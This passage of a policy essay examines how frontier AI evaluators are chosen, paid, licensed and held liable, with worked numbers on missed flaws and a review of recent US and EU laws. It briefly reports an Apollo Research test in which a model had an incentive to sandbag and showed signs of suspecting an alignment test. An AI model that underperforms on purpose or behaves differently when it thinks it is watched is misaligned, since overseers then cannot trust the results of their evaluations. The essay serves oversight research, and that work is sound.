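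The list covers computing, methods and much of the access. It includes how long a test took but not how many people worked on it or how skilled they were, and it doesn't mention planted flaws. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, the area where searches are hardest to judge.

The playbook's example from Apollo Research shows how a null result can be reported carefully. Apollo let GPT-5.5 learn that high scores might block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose, and the model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of those samples, compared with none in a version without the incentive. Reporting both findings gives readers the reassuring result and a good reason not to rely on it too much.

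### What published reports contain

Brundage and colleagues found that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld its negative findings. They propose that every audit state one of four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

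Companies haven't promised much more. Stelling and colleagues scored the median safety framework at 18% overall and the best, Anthropic's, at 34%. They also found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A reader can't easily object that a red team spent too few hours if the company never committed to a number.

Anthropic publishes some figures on effort. Trajectory Labs' testing of Claude Fable 5.1 took 74 hours and 6,500 requests, or about one request every 41 seconds. At that rate, the testers probably automated much of the work, and the 74 hours may include time when a script ran unattended. These figures help rule out a token effort, but they don't measure the testers' skill.

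Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for security incidents came closer to measuring detection, but finding all four known incidents gives a lower bound on d of only 0.47. Even that bound is too high, because the staff knew about the four incidents when they designed the search and could have adjusted it until it found them. Before the next search, someone outside the team could hide 20 invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

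## Taking appointment and payment out of the developer's hands

Developers invite nearly all the outsiders who examine their unreleased models, and pay some of them. In Gujarat, auditors became much more accurate once factories could no longer choose or pay them and other people re-measured some of their readings. A similar system for AI would need someone other than the developer to raise the money, license and assign evaluators, settle disputes over access and remove evaluators who do bad work.

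### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a shared fund. Each would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Anthropic and Accenture have each promised at least $1 billion over five years to their joint work, so a levy of this size looks affordable and may be too small.

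An evaluator paid from a common fund doesn't lose a client when it annoys one company. But all the contributing companies would still benefit from lenient evaluations, and if contributions were voluntary, they could all pay less after a year of harsh ones. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the first money. That would get the fund started quickly but would make it depend on the companies' goodwill.

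Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring AI companies to pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale. They point to the fees that American public companies pay to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors. They also cite the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 for government review of their trials. Neither AI companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

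A developer could also fund evaluators through a trust it can't revoke. Meta put $130 million into one for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, but the Board still relies on Meta for further funding. Taxpayers could fund evaluators instead, which would end their dependence on the industry's money but expose them to budget cuts. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US government and vehicle makers, and has separate committees review its research.

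Kalkar and colleagues would divide their fund into five accounts: ordinary evaluations, a protected reserve, new methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. The reserve would pay for repeating evaluations, retesting and responding to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. It could therefore pay for checks on AI evaluations like the return visits in Gujarat.

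### Shopping for a clean report

Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another. AI developers could shop around for evaluators in the same way, and this would work even if every evaluator were honest.

Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 systems have a flaw, and that an evaluator has a 90% chance of catching it. If each developer gets one evaluation, 30 flawed systems receive clean reports, and 4% of systems with clean reports are flawed. If developers can secretly try up to three evaluators and publish only a clean report, 81 flawed systems receive clean reports, and the share rises to 10%. Lenient evaluators would raise that share further, and would attract the most business.

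Kalkar and colleagues propose that the fund's administrator choose the evaluator through a committee whose members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict of interest. Evaluators would bid by submitting a work plan. The committee would first reject plans with inadequate technique, expertise or security, then compare the costs of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a necessary skill, but could not choose the replacement.

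A lottery would be harder to manipulate than a committee, but it could assign a biology specialist to test a hacking agent. Drawing only from evaluators qualified for the job would avoid most of that problem. Either system would also need to limit objections, or a company could keep rejecting evaluators until it got a lenient one.

A less drastic rule would let developers keep choosing their evaluators but make them register each evaluation before it starts, as drug companies do with clinical trials. Readers could then see when a developer had dropped two evaluators before publishing a clean report from a third. Registration would not stop a developer from picking a lenient evaluator first.

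### Paying for work without paying for answers

In Kalkar and colleagues' design, evaluators get paid when they reach agreed milestones, such as handing over their evidence. They earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Not paying extra for failures removes a reason to exaggerate them, but it also removes the direct reward that makes bounty hunters search.

The evaluator's remaining incentive is to keep getting work. Suppose that future assignments are worth $1 million to an evaluator, and that it would lose them if the licensing body discovered that it had missed a flaw. If the body discovers 2% of misses, finding a flaw is worth $20,000 to the evaluator. With the earlier figures (a 30% prior, a cost of $100 an hour and a λ of 0.01), it gains nothing by searching. If the body discovers 25% of misses, finding a flaw is worth $250,000, and the evaluator searches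 for up to 233 hours. If it has found nothing by then, the chance that a flaw exists is 4%.

A pooled fund that paid only for first evaluations, and not for checking them, could therefore get very little effort from evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting reviews of an evaluator's past work affect its future assignments. They also suggest slipping disguised tests into evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. For red teamers, this would mean planting flaws for them to find.

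### "Insufficient evidence" as a finding

An evaluator that the developer didn't choose may meet more resistance when it asks for access. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator write down, before testing, the question it wants to answer, the version of the system it will examine and the evidence it needs. The licensing body would check that the requests were proportionate. A developer that objected would have to offer an alternative, and if the two sides couldn't agree, an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from large online platforms.

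Even with a binding decision, an evaluator can't get records that don't exist, and some companies may refuse to comply. The evaluator could then report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithm and failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely answers.

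Suppose developers withhold important logs for 150 of the 300 flawed systems and, for innocent reasons, 70 of the 700 sound ones. Evaluators catch 90% of flaws when they have the logs and find nothing when they don't.

| Verdicts allowed | Systems with a clean report | Share of those that are flawed | Systems with "insufficient evidence" | Share of those that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw found, or none found | 865 | 19% | – | – |
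| Also "insufficient evidence" | 645 | 2% | 220 | 68% |

Allowing evaluators to return a verdict of insufficient evidence makes clean reports far more reliable. It also makes a developer's refusal to hand over logs count against its system, which gives developers of sound systems a reason to hand them over. But evaluators can use this verdict to avoid making a judgment, because it can never turn out to be wrong. They should have to name the missing evidence and say when they asked for it.

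Kalkar and colleagues would give the full findings to the company and the licensing body, and to a regulator or court when someone had to act on them. The public would get only a short statement of the result, scope and limits. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, though heavily redacted, probably told readers more than such a statement would.

### Licensing evaluators and removing them

A government agency can enforce its licences by law, but the politicians who oversee it may not want strict evaluators. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would give most of the licensing to CAISI, which is also responsible for promoting American AI.

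A non-profit could pay higher salaries than a government body and would be less affected by elections. A non-profit already accredits American engineering degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation but would need government approval for its standards. Kalkar and colleagues are open to either a government body or a non-profit, provided that it does no evaluations itself.

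AI companies could capture either the body that licenses evaluators or the one that assigns them, because they employ so many of the people who understand the subject. California's SB 813, for example, requires the state to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors may expose one another's self-serving suggestions, but they all gain from easy standards. Separating the two powers limits the damage, since a captured licensing body could license lenient evaluators but could not assign one to a particular company. Kalkar and colleagues weaken this protection somewhat by placing the fund's administrator inside the licensing body, though with separate governance.

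If several states issue licences, a lenient evaluator could also apply to the least demanding state. Other states and large customers would then have to decide whose licences to accept.

The licensing body that Kalkar and colleagues propose would look for bad evaluators by inspecting high-stakes evaluations, any that drew credible complaints, and some chosen at random. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. One that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new work and could lose its licence.

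A minister or an industry lobby could try to use the same power against an evaluator that had embarrassed a company. Licensing bodies could copy a safeguard from Meta's trust, where trustees with fixed terms must consent before anyone can end a Board member's contract.

### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator can take no money from the developer and still know only what the developer tells it. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 represents the best of current practice, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-2 requires auditors to have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, auditors would make even fewer assumptions,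 but nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

Even if the auditor were chosen by lottery, a finding of nothing at AAL-1 could be wrong because the company's account of its own monitoring was wrong. Auditors also need to control the machines they run their tests on. Adan and colleagues found that in three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but has no documented role in running a model. A fund that paid evaluators' fees but left them to borrow computing power from developers would keep them in a similar position.

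Brundage and colleagues would let developers keep paying their auditors for now. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and they know the practical problems well, but their organisations could gain from more demand for audits.

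### What the laws require

No law or code in the table below assigns an evaluator to a developer.

| Rule | Status | Must developers get an evaluation? | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026, audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year | The developer, which also pays |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026, criteria due by 2028 | No | The developer, which may also pay |
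| California AB 1405 | Became law 9 September 2026, registry due by 2029 | No | The developer, from registered auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No | The state approves up to five for a pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, every six months, if it passes | The Commerce Department would license the candidates |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | In some cases, for developers that sign | The developer |

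Illinois is the first state to make independent audits compulsory, although its law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law covers developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their auditors must have expertise in the safety of such models. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, an auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first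 time and up to $3 million after that.

However, the Illinois auditor has to judge whether the developer substantially complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the red-team exercise it had promised without asking what the exercise missed. A clean audit would then give evidence that a search took place, but little evidence about d, the chance that the search would find a flaw.

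Illinois can also charge large developers a shared fee to cover the state's costs of running the law. The fee doesn't pay for the audits, but a later law could use the same method to collect money for a common fund.

California's SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. According to the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations must be free of the assessed company's control. They can accept "reasonable market rates" from that company, but not fees that depend on the result. In Gujarat, the market rate for an audit was well below the cost of doing one properly, so paying the market rate may not cover a serious search. The law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations.

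Under AB 1405, from 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, the public can report auditors' misconduct, and the state can remove them from the register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened one safeguard before passing the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company can therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

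Connecticut's pilot gives companies a reason to volunteer, because those that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. The FRONTIER AI Act would make evaluation compulsory for the largest developers and have licensed evaluators verify that these developers are reducing catastrophic risks.

Koivula and Tlaie note that the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act sets out when developers need independent assessments. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers that sign find their own evaluators. The European AI Office's separate power to appoint experts and send them into a company comes closer to taking the choice of evaluator away from developers, but the Office can use it only in the circumstances the Act specifies.

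### Too few experts and too little time

Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and developers' staff belong to the same community and hold similar views about which risks matter. Changing who assigns evaluators would not help if every candidate would overlook the same flaw. The fund could pay to train people from other fields, and the committee could give repeat evaluations to teams with different methods. Newcomers might be less skilled at first, but they can still add more than another team that works like the original one.

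Rules on independence would shrink the pool of evaluators further. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude people who own shares in the company under evaluation, but many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them and still own shares in them. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling the company advice or repairs. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

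Some critics think licensing has come too early. According to Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and warned that a registry would breed distrust. Kalkar and colleagues agree that many of the standards don't exist yet. They would first license evaluators on what a licensing body can already check, such as expertise and record-keeping, and add requirements as methods improve. Until then, a licence would be weak evidence that an evaluator can find problems.

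Delay is a harder problem. Kalkar and colleagues cite an estimate that leading labs release a new model about every two months, so an annual audit could miss five or six releases. A newer model could come out before bidding, objections and arbitration were finished. A fund could save time by assigning an evaluator to a company for two years rather than to a single model, but the evaluator's staff would then have time to make friends at the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest thorough reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's decision-making, with quicker reviews after major releases and automated checks in between. An audit's conclusions would lapse once their main assumptions stopped being true.

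There is little direct evidence on how much the developer's money distorts AI evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which developers pay to submit models to a leaderboard and get early information about its tests. In two runs with AI models playing the companies, payment widened the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction by only 0.01 on average. Payment also made the market less concentrated in those runs, but tended to make it more concentrated in 30 runs with simpler, rule-following companies. The evidence from Gujarat and from bond ratings deserves much more weight, because two runs can't establish the size of an effect and buying extra attempts at a leaderboard is quite different from hiring a red team.

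### Making an evaluator pay for a false null

An evaluator that could lose money by missing a flaw has a reason to keep looking. Suppose it thinks that missing a flaw would give it a 10% chance of owing $10 million for the harm caused. Finding the flaw would save it $1 million on average. With the same costs and prior as before, it would search for 375 hours and leave a 1% chance of a flaw. But if the evaluator owned only $1 million, a court could not collect more than that, so finding the flaw would save it $100,000 on average. It would stop after 135 hours, leaving a 10% chance of a flaw.

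Liability would lead evaluators to raise their fees, hedge their conclusions and report more flaws they are unsure about, and small evaluators might leave the field. Courts could limit liability to careless searches, but evaluators would then have little reason to do more than the accepted minimum. Victims would also have to trace the harm to one model and prove that a proper search would have found the flaw.

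A common fund could avoid going to court by holding back part of each fee for a year and keeping it if someone else found a flaw that the evaluator should have caught. Legislators might have to permit this explicitly, because California and Illinois ban fees that depend on the result, and only evaluators that had reported finding nothing would lose the money.

By contrast, the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* would, according to Kalkar and colleagues, protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, so they would not be liable for a merely careless null. Evaluators need some protection, since a developer could sue to punish an honest but damaging report. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who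 follow established good practice. Legislators could stop developers from suing over honest findings, which would raise r, the chance that outsiders hear of a flaw. They could still let victims sue over careless searches, which would preserve the incentive to raise d.

Giving developers legal protection in return for a clean report gives them more reason to prefer a lenient evaluator. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version of that bill might have shielded developers from liability in lawsuits over certified models. The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. Stronger protection would have persuaded more companies to volunteer, but it would also have strengthened the incentive to choose a lenient evaluator.

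An insurer, rather than the developer, could choose the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. An insurer covering an AI developer could likewise hire the red team and charge the developer less if the red team found nothing. The insurer would want an accurate answer because it would have to pay for harm caused by any flaw the red team missed.

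Relying on insurers works only if developers are liable for the harm their models do, since otherwise they have little reason to buy insurance. AI models are also harder to insure than boilers, because one flaw could affect millions of users at once. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require explicit cover from the AI companies they buy from. Even then, an insurer whose policy paid out at most $100 million would have no financial reason to search harder for flaws that could do $1 billion of damage than for flaws that could do $100 million.
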